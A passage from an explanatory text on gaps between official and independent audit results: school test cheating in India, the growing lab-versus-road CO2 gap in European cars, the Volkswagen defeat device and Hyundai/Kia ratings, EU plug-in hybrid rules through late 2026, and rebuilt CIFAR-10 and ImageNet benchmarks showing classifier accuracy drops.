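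In February 2017, a month after the official test, Singh's team retested pupils in 283 schools on some of the same multiple-choice questions. The researchers supplied their own supervisors and marked the papers centrally. In mathematics, pupils answered 25.1% of the questions correctly on the retest, 38.9 percentage points below the 64% in the official records. In Hindi, they answered 37.9% correctly, 33.8 points below the official figure.

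Because the retest reused the questions, a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap, and any pupils who remembered the answers would have made it smaller. This design can't detect coaching for those particular questions, but it isolates the effect of who gives and marks the test.

Pupils might still have scored lower on the retest because they tried less or had forgotten what they revised for the official exam. Singh checked this by comparing year groups within the same schools. In grade 8, the state had issued several versions of the question paper to make copying harder, and sent the answers to another school for marking. The mathematics gap was about 54 points in grade 7 and roughly half that in grade 8. The Hindi gap was about 36 points in grades 6 and 7, and 27 points smaller in grade 8. Low effort or forgetting should have affected grade 8 pupils too, so much of the gap in the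 lower grades was probably due to cheating.

Singh's team also watched official tests in 52 classrooms and saw pupils copying in nearly all of them. Some teachers gave hints or helped pupils correct their answers. One teacher told the researchers that honest results would bring an official "with a stick" asking why pupils were doing badly. The cheating supports Phelps's point that scores can be badly inflated without formal stakes, though teachers still feared consequences.

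Scores were inflated most for the weakest pupils, but better pupils and schools still tended to score higher than worse ones. Officials could therefore use the results to find struggling schools, but not to count how many pupils had reached a given standard.

A random control group would not have worked here as it did in Chicago, because randomly chosen classes would have had inflated scores too. Singh instead randomly assigned more than 2,400 schools in a second state, Andhra Pradesh, to give the official test either on paper, run by their own staff, or on tablets brought by an outside government official. Pupils in the paper group scored 16 to 20 percentage points higher on the official test than on an independent retest. In the tablet group, the difference was much smaller, and mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

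Singh also used a statistical check, developed by Italian researchers, to look for odd answers. It flagged 38% to 43% of the classes that took the test on paper, compared with 2% to 5% of those that used tablets. He argues that where cheating is this common, governments should focus on making scores harder to manipulate rather than on finding individual cheats.

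## Cars, 2001 to 2015: the growing gap between laboratory and road

European carmakers paid the companies that measured their cars' fuel consumption, and no regulator checked the results on the road. This gave them an advantage similar to that of schools in Madhya Pradesh, which ran their own official tests. By 2016 new cars used over a third more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, largely because of testing methods that the rules allowed.

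### How the laboratory test worked

The official test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which regulators last amended in the 1990s. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, describe the procedure. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a chassis dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars. One cycle simulated city driving and another highway driving. Testers captured the exhaust gases and calculated fuel consumption from them. Nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes carbon dioxide (CO2), so fuel consumption and CO2 emissions are two ways of stating the same result.

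A car on a dynamometer's rollers doesn't have to push through the air, so the rollers must supply the missing resistance. To measure this resistance, testers let a car coast on a track and recorded how quickly it slowed down. This *coast-down test* produced the car's road load coefficients, which set the resistance of the rollers. Lower coefficients made the laboratory test easier. Regulators did not verify the coefficients, and the public could not see them.

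The NEDC was not originally meant to measure fuel consumption or CO2, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation (ICCT, 2013). This became a serious problem once fines and taxes depended on the results. The European Union announced a CO2 standard for new cars in 2007, passed it into law in 2009 and began to enforce it in 2012. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that carmakers would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had left their fleets unchanged. Several countries also started to tax cars by their official emissions.

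### How researchers measured the road value

Without official road measurements, researchers used drivers' own fuel records. The ICCT relied heavily on Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log the distance they drive and the fuel they buy. Drivers start with a full tank, so later purchases show how much fuel the car has used. The researchers divided each car's total fuel by its total distance and compared the result with the official figure for the same model and engine.

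They expressed the gap as a percentage of the official value:

$$g = \frac{C_{\text{road}} - C_{\text{official}}}{C_{\text{official}}}$$

Here $C$ is CO2 per kilometre. If a car's official figure is 120 grams per kilometre (g/km) but it emits 156 g/km on the road, the gap is 30%. The sign has the same meaning as it does for the audit gap.

Road driving includes hills, traffic and bad weather, so it is not a parallel form of the laboratory test, and some gap would remain even if every carmaker tested its cars fairly. The growth of the gap is more informative than its size, if drivers and roads did not change much over the same years.

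People who log their fuel might also drive differently from everyone else. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) checked this against the German Mobility Panel, a survey designed to represent the population, and found similar gaps. An earlier edition (Tietge, Mock and colleagues, 2017) found that drivers who called themselves economical had a gap 7 percentage points smaller than that of balanced drivers, while speedy drivers had one 9 points larger. But the gap grew in all three groups, and the mix of styles stayed fairly constant, so driving style does not explain the growth.

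### From 4% to 37%

The ICCT now estimates that the gap grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to a peak of about 37% for those registered in 2016 (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*). The 2017 edition gave 9% and 42% for the same years.

Most of the difference at the peak probably comes from which cars the researchers counted. The 2017 figure combined 14 sources from eight countries and gave equal weight to private cars, with a gap of 39%, and company cars, with a gap of 45%. Drivers of company cars spend more time at highway speeds and have less reason to save fuel. The 2026 figure uses only the German fuel logs, which come mainly from private cars. In the 2017 edition, those logs alone showed a gap of 38%, one percentage point above the new peak.

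The researchers also changed how they convert fuel into CO2. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) uses 2.34 kg of CO2 per litre of petrol and 2.68 kg per litre of diesel, while the 2026 edition uses 2.278 and 2.631. For cars built in 2018, the 2024 edition gave an NEDC gap of 32.7%. The new factors would reduce that to about 29% for petrol cars and 30% for diesels, and the 2026 edition gives 30%. These revisions affect the size of the gap much more than its growth, which is 33 percentage points from 2001 to 2016 in both the 2017 and 2026 editions.

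In the German logs, the difference between road and official emissions rose from 12 g/km in 2001 to 49 g/km in 2016. The percentage gap also grew because official emissions fell, which made any given difference in grams a larger share of the official figure. Tietge and colleagues calculated that the gap would still have reached 29% if official emissions had stayed at their 2001 level.

Reynaert and Sallee found an even larger increase in Dutch data. They used about 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers, most of them in company cars. The drivers paid with a fuel card and typed in their mileage at the pump. The gap was between 12% and 20% for cars released from 1998 to 2006, and almost 55% for those released in 2014. It rose substantially for all ten makes with the most data. When the researchers compared versions of the same model and adjusted for when and how far people drove, the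 gap still rose by about 41 percentage points. Also adjusting for the car's age reduced the rise to 34 points.

The timing suggests that carmakers were responding to the new rules. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement in official fuel consumption since the rules began was false. However, the rules affected all carmakers at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

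### Where the gap came from

An independent rerun of the laboratory test is the most direct evidence that carmakers' own results were too favourable. The Dutch research organisation TNO had cars tested under the NEDC procedure and found that they generally emitted 20 g/km more than their declared values (TNO, 2016). Like Singh's retest in India, this repeated the official test under different supervision. Both measurements came from the laboratory, so differences between laboratory and road can't explain the result. The 20 g/km excludes whatever carmakers gained from overly favourable coast-down tests.

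Carmakers could lower their laboratory results by using the tolerances in the rules. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) describes how they had some freedom over the battery's charge, the driver's technique and the use of pre-series parts. A car with a full battery, for example, doesn't have to burn fuel to recharge it. In research for the UK Committee on Climate Change's *Impact of real-world driving on emissions from UK cars and vans*, the consultancy Element Energy and the ICCT estimated that laboratory tolerances and flexibilities accounted for more than half of the gap.

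Carmakers could also prepare a car for the coast-down test. They removed side mirrors and roof racks, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. Some fitted tyres with low rolling resistance, one of the flexibilities that TNO (2012) lists. Independent organisations measured higher road load coefficients than the carmakers had submitted. A separate study attributed more than a third of the gap to these coefficients. It used different methods from the study that attributed over half of the gap to laboratory tolerances, so the two shares cannot be added together.

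Technology explains a smaller part of the gap. Hybrid engines and stop-start systems, which switch the engine off when the car is stopped, saved proportionally more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. Testers also left the air conditioning and entertainment systems off, but by 2016 nearly every new car had them, and drivers used fuel to run them.

Only some of these causes are gaming. Carmakers taped up test cars to improve the result without improving the cars they sold. They fitted air conditioning because customers wanted it, and the test did not measure the extra fuel it used. Both practices were generally legal. Reynaert and Sallee note that European rules did not expressly prohibit modified test cars, and ICCT stressed that its analysis gave no sign of illegal conduct.

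The gap tended to jump when carmakers introduced a new generation of a model, which fits the idea that they optimised each new car for the test. But researchers disagree about how much of the official progress was false. An earlier TNO report for the European Commission attributed at least a third of the official reduction in emissions, about 9 g/km, to manipulation of the test, according to Zemo Partnership's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'*. Reynaert and Sallee's 65% is much higher, perhaps because their data include later years, when the gap was widening fastest. Another TNO report (2016) called the gap "well known but poorly understood".

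The gap stopped growing after 2015. Carmakers had met that year's target early and were under less pressure, and they may also have run out of tolerances to exploit. The EU phased in a more realistic laboratory test from 2017 and later required fuel meters in new cars.

### Who gained and who lost

Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap cost a typical buyer about €400 a year in unexpected fuel. Reynaert and Sallee argue that buyers were still better off, because honest compliance would have cost them more.

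They weigh two effects on buyers. Buyers who believe a false fuel figure may choose the wrong car and end up worse off. But a carmaker that can't game the test must meet the standard some other way, such as by changing its prices to sell more of the efficient models that buyers like less. Gaming avoids some of the cost of doing this, and competition leads carmakers to pass part of the saving on to buyers. In simulations based on European car sales, buyers' benefit from lower prices was about ten times the harm from bad choices, over a wide range of assumptions. Reynaert and Sallee (2021) kept this conclusion in the published version of their paper.

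The €400 estimate is consistent with this because it measures something different. It compares what buyers paid for fuel with what the label led them to expect, while the simulations compare how buyers fared with how they would have fared if carmakers had met the standard honestly. The result also depends on having a standard. Without one, gaming only makes a car look better than it is, so the carmaker can charge more and buyers lose.

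The benefit to buyers does not account for the harm to the climate. Reynaert and Sallee value the missing emission reductions at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming that each ton of CO2 does $40 of damage. Governments lost revenue from taxes based on official emissions, about €10 billion across 11 countries in 2016 according to a study that Tietge and colleagues cite. Carmakers that reported realistic figures also lost, because competitors that gamed the test could meet the same targets more cheaply. In the simulations, a carmaker that gamed the test while its rivals stayed honest gained roughly three times as much with the emissions standard as without it.

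### Volkswagen: from a gap to proof

Volkswagen's fraud involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and at first a different country, the United States. Diesel engines emit these gases, which can damage the lungs, and the United States limits them strictly. Engineers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. Their *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson and colleagues, 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

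The two Volkswagens that failed on the road had passed when the engineers tested them in a California regulator's laboratory, so a specially prepared test car could not explain the gap. The BMW's results also showed that a diesel could largely meet the limit in ordinary driving. But none of this proved cheating, because an exhaust system that worked badly outside laboratory conditions might have produced the same results.

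Volkswagen offered explanations of that kind when California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked about the results. It blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the cars' software. California's regulator then retested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and emissions were still too high. The tests ruled out the company's innocent explanations one by one but did not show what was causing the excess.

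The regulators also pressed Volkswagen by refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale until the company explained the emissions. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a *defeat device*, in this case software that detected the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The admission established that the company had built the device deliberately. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

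Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, then confirmed how it worked by analysing the code in the cars' engine computers, which gave direct evidence that didn't depend on Volkswagen's account. Part of the code compared the distance the car had travelled since starting with the distance expected at that moment in a known test. If the car departed from the expected pattern, the software switched to a mode with higher emissions. The researchers examined about 900 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, although code alone can't show which managers knew about the mechanism.

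When a carmaker uses a legal test flexibility such as over-inflating the tyres, it alters the car, and a customer who did the same would also use less fuel. A defeat device detects the test and changes how an otherwise unaltered car behaves. Repeating the laboratory test on an ordinary showroom car can expose special preparation, but a defeat device will detect the second test too, and the car will pass again. Only a test that the software did not detect, such as driving on real roads, could reveal Volkswagen's gap.

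Some cases fall between the two. Reynaert and Sallee mention that a carmaker could tune an engine to be efficient at the exact speeds and accelerations of the official cycle. The engine would do well on every repeat of the test and worse elsewhere, without needing to detect the test. A road measurement would show a gap here too, so someone would have to examine the engine's software to tell tuning from detection.

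### Hyundai and Kia: a small gap with a large penalty

In 2012 the EPA found that many Hyundai and Kia cars used more fuel in its laboratory than the companies had reported. American fuel ratings also came largely from carmakers' own tests, but the EPA retested some cars to check the results. Drivers had complained to the agency about the fuel consumption of one model, the Hyundai Elantra.

Hyundai and Kia lowered the fuel economy ratings of most of their 2012 and 2013 models, usually by one or two miles per gallon, or 3% to 7% for a car rated at 30 miles per gallon. They blamed procedural errors in their coast-down tests. When the US government announced a settlement in 2014, it alleged that they had picked favourable results from a large number of tests instead of using the average. The companies agreed to a $100 million penalty without admitting liability.

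The retest proved that the published ratings were wrong. It could not show whether the companies had been careless or had acted deliberately, because that depended on how they had selected and processed their test data. A lab retest was enough to expose the problem because the cars had no software to hide it.

The size of a gap was therefore a poor guide to whether a company had broken the law. European carmakers reached an average gap of about 37% mostly by legal means, while Hyundai and Kia paid a large penalty over a gap of a few per cent. Volkswagen's gap was very large, but regulators could prove fraud only after the company confessed. In each case, investigators had to look beyond the two scores to the wording of the rules, the company's test records or the software in the car.

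## Cars since 2017: a new test, road limits and meters in every car

Starting in 2017, the European Union introduced a more demanding laboratory test for cars, limited the pollutants that cars may emit on real roads, and later required fuel meters in new cars with engines. The gap between official and road CO2 emissions roughly halved for petrol and diesel cars. For plug-in hybrids, which run partly on a battery charged from a socket, the gap is many times larger and still growing.

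### A more realistic laboratory test

The Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC for new models in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. The car still runs on rollers, but for 30 minutes instead of 20, at higher speeds and with harder acceleration. Testers must account for the added weight of optional equipment. They also correct the result if the battery loses charge during the test, so starting with a full battery no longer helps.

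The new test narrowed the gap by raising the official figures. According to the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), official emissions of combustion cars are on average 21% higher under the WLTP than under the NEDC. The Commission put the NEDC gap at about 40% by 2017, so the same cars should have a WLTP gap of

$$\frac{1.40}{1.21} - 1 \approx 0.16$$

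or 16%. The German fuel logs show a similar drop. Díaz and colleagues found that cars registered in 2018, when both tests were in use, had an average gap of 30% under the NEDC and about 8% under the WLTP.

### Limits on the road

The EU also began to require road tests for pollutants, called Real Driving Emissions tests. Testers attach portable instruments to the exhaust, much as the West Virginia engineers did with the Volkswagens, and drive for about an hour and a half to two hours through towns and countryside and on motorways. The car must stay within limits for nitrogen oxides and the number of soot particles. The first road limit for nitrogen oxides was 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Regulators later tightened it to 1.43 times, which leaves a margin for the lower accuracy of portable instruments.

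A road test defeats software like Volkswagen's, although a carmaker could still tune a car for the kinds of trip the rules count as valid. The road limits do not cover CO2, so they cannot close the gap between official and real-world fuel use.

### A meter in the car

Since 2021, the EU has required new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars to have meters that record the total fuel used and distance driven. Carmakers download this data wirelessly or when a car comes in for a service, and since May 2023 national authorities have also had to collect it at roadworthiness inspections. The European Environment Agency then links each car's record to its official laboratory value. Battery-electric cars were initially exempt, and a 2026 European Commission regulation postponed their metering requirement until 2030.

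The meter runs whenever the car does, so there is no separate test for software to detect. However, carmakers must demonstrate that their own meters are accurate, and at first they also collected all the data. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset, which covers 9.0 million cars, now includes records collected by 22 countries.

The first results overstated the gap, probably because they came from an unusual group of cars. For 617,194 cars registered in 2021, the European Commission found a 21% gap in petrol and diesel models. Ford's German company and Mercedes-Benz accounted for 43% of the cars in the data, and the petrol and diesel cars were heavier than average. Díaz and colleagues later analysed about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023 and put the gap for the 2021 cars at 18%.

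They found a gap of 19% for cars registered in 2023, but the rise is uncertain because only 13% of that year's cars had reported data. The researchers reached 19% by weighting each type of car by the number sold. A simple average would have given a gap of over 22%, and the difference between the two results is larger than the reported rise.

The meters also allow comparisons between carmakers. Over the three years, the average gap was 9% for Toyota's combustion cars and 26% for Renault's and Fiat's. The data can't show how much of this difference comes from the cars and how much from their drivers.

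### Why the logs and the meters disagree

For the same three years, the German logs show a gap of only 11% to 12%. The ICCT's 2024 edition reported a larger gap from the logs, 14% for cars built in 2022, up from 8% in 2018. The newer factors for converting fuel into CO2 would alone reduce the 14% to between 11% and 12%. But they should also have reduced the 2018 figure, which the 2026 edition still gives as about 8%, so the data or method must also have changed in other ways. The gap has grown since 2018 in both editions, by six points in the older and three or four in the newer.

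Díaz and colleagues say it is unclear why the logs and the meters differ, but they suspect that car ownership is a large part of the reason. Company cars typically make up about 60% of new registrations in Europe, but few appear in the logs. An earlier ICCT study put their gap about 8 percentage points above that of private cars.

Suppose private cars have a gap of 12% and company cars one of 20%. A fleet in which 60% are company cars then has an average gap of

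$$0.4 \times 12\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 16.8\%$$

This would account for nearly five of the seven points between the two results for 2023. The calculation is rough because the 8-point difference comes from cars tested under the NEDC. Other differences may explain the rest. The logs cover only Germany, and the cars in them have official emissions about 7 g/km below the German average. Heavier cars, which the logs probably underrepresent, tend to have larger gaps.

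So both audits could be right. The logs are a better guide for a private buyer in Germany, and the meters are better for a regulator who wants to know what the whole European fleet emits. The two are closer on the trend, since both show a rise of about 1.5 points between 2021 and 2023.

### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid's official value depends on how often its owner is likely to charge it, which no laboratory can measure. Regulators therefore combine two laboratory results, using an assumed share of driving on battery power called the *utility factor*:

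$$C_{\text{official}} = U\,C_{\text{battery}} + (1-U)\,C_{\text{engine}}$$

Here $U$ is the utility factor, $C_{\text{battery}}$ is the car's CO2 per kilometre while it draws on the charge in its battery, and $C_{\text{engine}}$ is the figure once that charge has run out. The longer the car can run on its battery, the higher the utility factor.

The assumed share of electric driving has been far too high. In *Real-world CO₂ emissions of PHEVs are, on average, five times the official* (2025), the campaign group Transport & Environment compared it with meter data from cars registered from 2021 to 2023. The official values were based on an average share of 84%, but the true share was 27%.

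Suppose a car emits nothing while it uses its battery and 150 g/km afterwards. With a utility factor of 84%, its official value is 24 g/km. If its owner drives only 27% of the distance on the battery, the car emits 110 g/km on the road, even though both laboratory measurements were correct.

Real plug-in hybrids also burn fuel in electric mode, because the electric motor often lacks the power to move the car on its own. Transport & Environment put these emissions at 68 g/km, which would raise the road figure in the example to 128 g/km, close to the averages from the meters.

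| Cars registered in | Official CO2 (g/km) | Road CO2 (g/km) | Road value as a multiple of official | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 139 | 3.5 | European Commission |
| 2023 | 28 | 138 | 4.9 | Transport & Environment |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 6.0 | Transport & Environment |

The 2024 figures, from 220,000 cars, appear in Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* (2026). Díaz and colleagues averaged the gaps of individual cars and also found that, for 2023, road emissions were about five times the official value.

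Road emissions rose only slightly over these years while the official value fell by about 40%, so the gap grew mainly because plug-in hybrids got better ratings. The ratings most likely improved because newer models have a longer electric range, which gives them a higher utility factor. The exact size of the fall in the official value is uncertain because the 2021 sample was small and Mercedes-Benz supplied 39% of the plug-in hybrids.

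Carmakers blame plug-in hybrids' excess emissions on drivers who don't charge their cars. Transport & Environment blamed small batteries, weak electric motors and large engines in a press release that CleanTechnica republished as *EU to End Undercounting of Plug-in Hybrid Emissions* (2022). Both explanations have some support. Researchers at the German Öko-Institut found that plug-in hybrids use less fuel when charged more often, but that their average emissions do not generally fall below 64 g/km however often they are charged. Better charging habits would therefore remove much of the excess, but the cars would still emit far more than their ratings.

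The error is in the assumption that regulators wrote into the formula, so it arises even if nobody games the test. An independent laboratory that repeated the test on an ordinary showroom car would get much the same official value. Carmakers still benefit, because a plug-in hybrid that emits 145 g/km on the road counts as 24 g/km towards its maker's fleet average, which gives the company a reason to sell more plug-in hybrids. Including these cars raises the average gap from 18% to 47% across all makes, and to 163% for Volvo, where they make up a large share of sales.

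The effect on the climate target is large. Among new cars with an exhaust pipe, including plug-in hybrids, average official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 1%.

### Correcting the result without proving fault

In 2022 the EU decided to lower the utility factors in two steps, from 2025 and from 2027. This changes the official values without new tests or any finding of wrongdoing. If regulators cut the assumed share of electric driving from 84% to 50% for the car in the example, its official value would rise from 24 to 75 g/km. Transport & Environment expected the second step to make the ratings fully match road use. By 2025, the Öko-Institut had concluded that the correction needed to go further.

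The EU has also considered a broader correction for all cars. A 2019 law told the Commission to assess by 2026 whether it could use the meter data to adjust each carmaker's average emissions from 2030, so that the gap does not grow. In a simple version, the regulator would multiply the official average by the growth in the ratio of road to official emissions:

$$C_{\text{adjusted}} = C_{\text{official}} \times \frac{1+g_{\text{now}}}{1+g_{\text{start}}}$$

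Here $g$ is the carmaker's gap, in the current year and in a chosen starting year. If a carmaker reports an average of 100 g/km and its gap has grown from 18% to 21%, the regulator counts its average as 102.5 g/km. The ICCT proposes an equivalent approach, in which the regulator would lower the carmaker's future targets to make up for the excess.

This would remove much of the reward for improving a car only in the laboratory. It would also spare regulators the long search for proof that the Volkswagen case required. But the carmaker would be held responsible for any growth in the gap, including growth it did not cause. The gap could widen because the carmaker sold more cars to companies, or because its customers charged their plug-in hybrids less. It could also appear to widen because the mix of cars reporting data had changed, as the unweighted figures for 2023 show. A fair correction would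 need a representative sample, and it would still not correct the gap that already existed in the starting year.

National authorities must check the official CO2 values by testing cars already in use, and the rules also allow them to use meter data to decide which models to test. Chicago similarly used odd answers to choose which classes to retest.

### The dispute in late 2026

By September 2026, the European carmakers' association, ACEA, wanted the EU to cancel the second cut to the utility factors, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (2026). The cut would make it harder for carmakers to meet their 2030 fleet target, since plug-in hybrids would offset fewer emissions from other cars. The head of the VDA, Germany's car industry association, warned that the cut would endanger about 50,000 jobs in Germany alone, according to cash.ch's *EU-Kommission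 will mehr Zeit für Plug-in-Hybrid-Hersteller*. Several governments, including Germany's, also opposed an early change.

Opponents also argue that people charge their cars more where charging is cheap and easy, so governments should improve charging instead of penalising the technology. This may be a good reason to build chargers, but it doesn't justify a rating that counts electric driving people haven't done. The ICCT argued in December 2025 that the EU should apply the second cut and then review the factors regularly, because buyers would otherwise face higher fuel bills than the official figures suggest.

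In late November 2026, just before the cut was due to take effect for new models, the Commission proposed postponing it until 1 January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* notes that models with a shorter range would not be exempt. The Commission said the delay would give carmakers time to invest and encourage them to build cars with a longer electric range. From 2030, the Commission would regularly update the factors using data from the road.

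The Commission acknowledged that official values differ from road data, but said postponement would keep the discrepancy "stable", according to ABC Color's *Bruselas propone aplazar a 2030 actualización del cálculo de CO2 para híbridos* (2026). There is reason to doubt this, because road emissions rose from 3.5 to 6 times the official value between 2021 and 2024, before either cut took effect. The first cut should narrow the gap, but if carmakers respond to the exemption by extending electric range, the formula will again assume more electric driving, whether or not drivers charge their cars more.

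The VDA welcomed the proposal but objected that the relief would end in 2029, as ecomento reported in *Neue Emissionsberechnung für Plug-in-Hybride soll erst 2030 kommen* (2026). Transport & Environment wanted the EU to keep the cut. The postponement was not yet final at the end of November, and the part amending the older Euro 6 emission rules still had to go before the European Parliament and the member states.

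## Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020: rebuilding a famous test from scratch

In 2018 and 2019, a group of computer scientists tried to build parallel forms of two well-known tests for image classifiers, programs that choose a label such as "frog" or "truck" for a picture. They repeated the steps that had produced the original tests. All the classifiers scored lower on the new versions, but nearly all kept their place in the ranking.

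### Why researchers distrusted the scores

A classifier learns from one set of labelled pictures, and researchers then test it on others. Ideally they would keep the test pictures in a "vault" until the end, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts it, but in practice they post the pictures online for anyone to use. More than 15,000 papers report results on one such test, CIFAR-10, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

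Reusing a test can inflate scores even if nobody trains a classifier on the test pictures. Suppose a team builds 100 different classifiers that would each get 90% of all possible pictures right, and tests them on the same 10,000. If their errors are unrelated, the luckiest will score about 90.8%. The team publishes that one, and other teams build on it and choose their own top scorers the same way. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that the usual limits on statistical error no longer hold when earlier test results guide the design of later classifiers. This inflation is called *adaptive overfitting*.

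### Repeating the original procedure

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under keywords. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues took about 2,000 new pictures from the same collection and matched the original mix of keywords. The mix mattered because the most common keyword for aeroplanes was "stealth bomber", so a new test full of airliners would have been quite different from the original.

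One researcher followed the instructions given to the original student labellers, and another checked the choices, as the makers of CIFAR-10 had done. The researchers removed near-copies of the original pictures and didn't run any classifiers until the set was finished, so the results could not influence which pictures they chose.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues then did the same for ImageNet, a much larger test with 1,000 classes. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a particular object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*.

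The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures. The researchers used these to estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in each class, then chose ten new pictures per class to match that distribution. The table shows results for some of the classifiers they tested.

| Test | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Audit gap | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
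| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | +2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | +8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | +11.0 | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | +10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | +10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | +11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | +12.5 | 64 | 64 |

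Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the rebuilt ImageNet test. When an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses, the best classifier's accuracy fell by 6 points, equal to about five years of progress. Classifiers that scored higher on the original test generally still scored higher on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 their lead grew.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

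Recht and colleagues divided the gap into three terms. They wrote the equation in terms of error rates, but it works the same way for accuracy:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{random variation}}$$

Here $A$ is a classifier's accuracy, $S$ is the old test and $S'$ is the new one. $D$ is all the pictures the old procedure could have produced, and $D'$ is the equivalent for the new procedure. The first term measures how far the old score overstates the classifier's accuracy on pictures of the same kind, mainly because of tuning. The second measures the effect of any change in the kind of pictures, and the third measures the effect of chance variation in which pictures were drawn for the new test.

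Chance can't explain the results, because with 10,000 pictures, the margin of error on the new ImageNet accuracy is at most about one point at 95% confidence.

Adaptivity and distribution are harder to separate, because nobody can measure $A_D$ or $A_{D'}$ directly. One classifier's scores can't show which term matters, but comparing many classifiers can help. Newer classifiers came after more years of tuning on the same pictures, so they should have larger adaptivity terms and lose part of their advantage on the new test. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to 1.7.

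This doesn't necessarily mean that better classifiers coped better with the change. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference. If the new pictures are harder on average but their difficulty is equally spread out, the model implies

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}) - c$$

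where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $c$ depends on how much harder the pictures are. A classifier near 100% then loses only a few points, while one near 50% loses many.

With $c = 0.45$, this formula predicts the new accuracy to within half a point for all seven CIFAR-10 classifiers in the paper's summary table. The oldest and newest methods therefore scored as if the new test were simply harder, with no extra loss for those tuned longest. On ImageNet, $c = 0.34$ fits the eight listed classifiers to within about a point. The two oldest did slightly better than predicted and the six newer ones slightly worse, so a little adaptive overfitting remains possible.

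Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. If tuning had inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same and the comparison would not have revealed the inflation.

### Three new tests from the same pictures

To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, the researchers built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool and removed wrongly labelled pictures from each. The first, which produced the results above, matched the original test in how often workers had selected the pictures. The second used pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the third used the most frequently selected pictures in each class.

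| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most frequently selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy differed by 14 points between the first and third versions, about the same as the range across nearly all neural networks newer than AlexNet. Whoever builds an audit test can therefore create a large gap, or none, just by choosing how clear the pictures must be.

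The matched version should have avoided this problem. Its pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the originals, so they looked slightly easier if anything. Puzzlingly, accuracy still fell by nearly 12 points.

### How matching made the test harder

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the drop in accuracy to the way the new pictures were matched to the old ones. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so its selection frequency was a noisy estimate of the share of people in general who would select it. The Flickr pictures were also worse on average than ImageNet's, because ImageNet's makers had already removed the unclear ones. A Flickr picture selected by eight of ten workers was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be an unclear one that scored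 well by chance.

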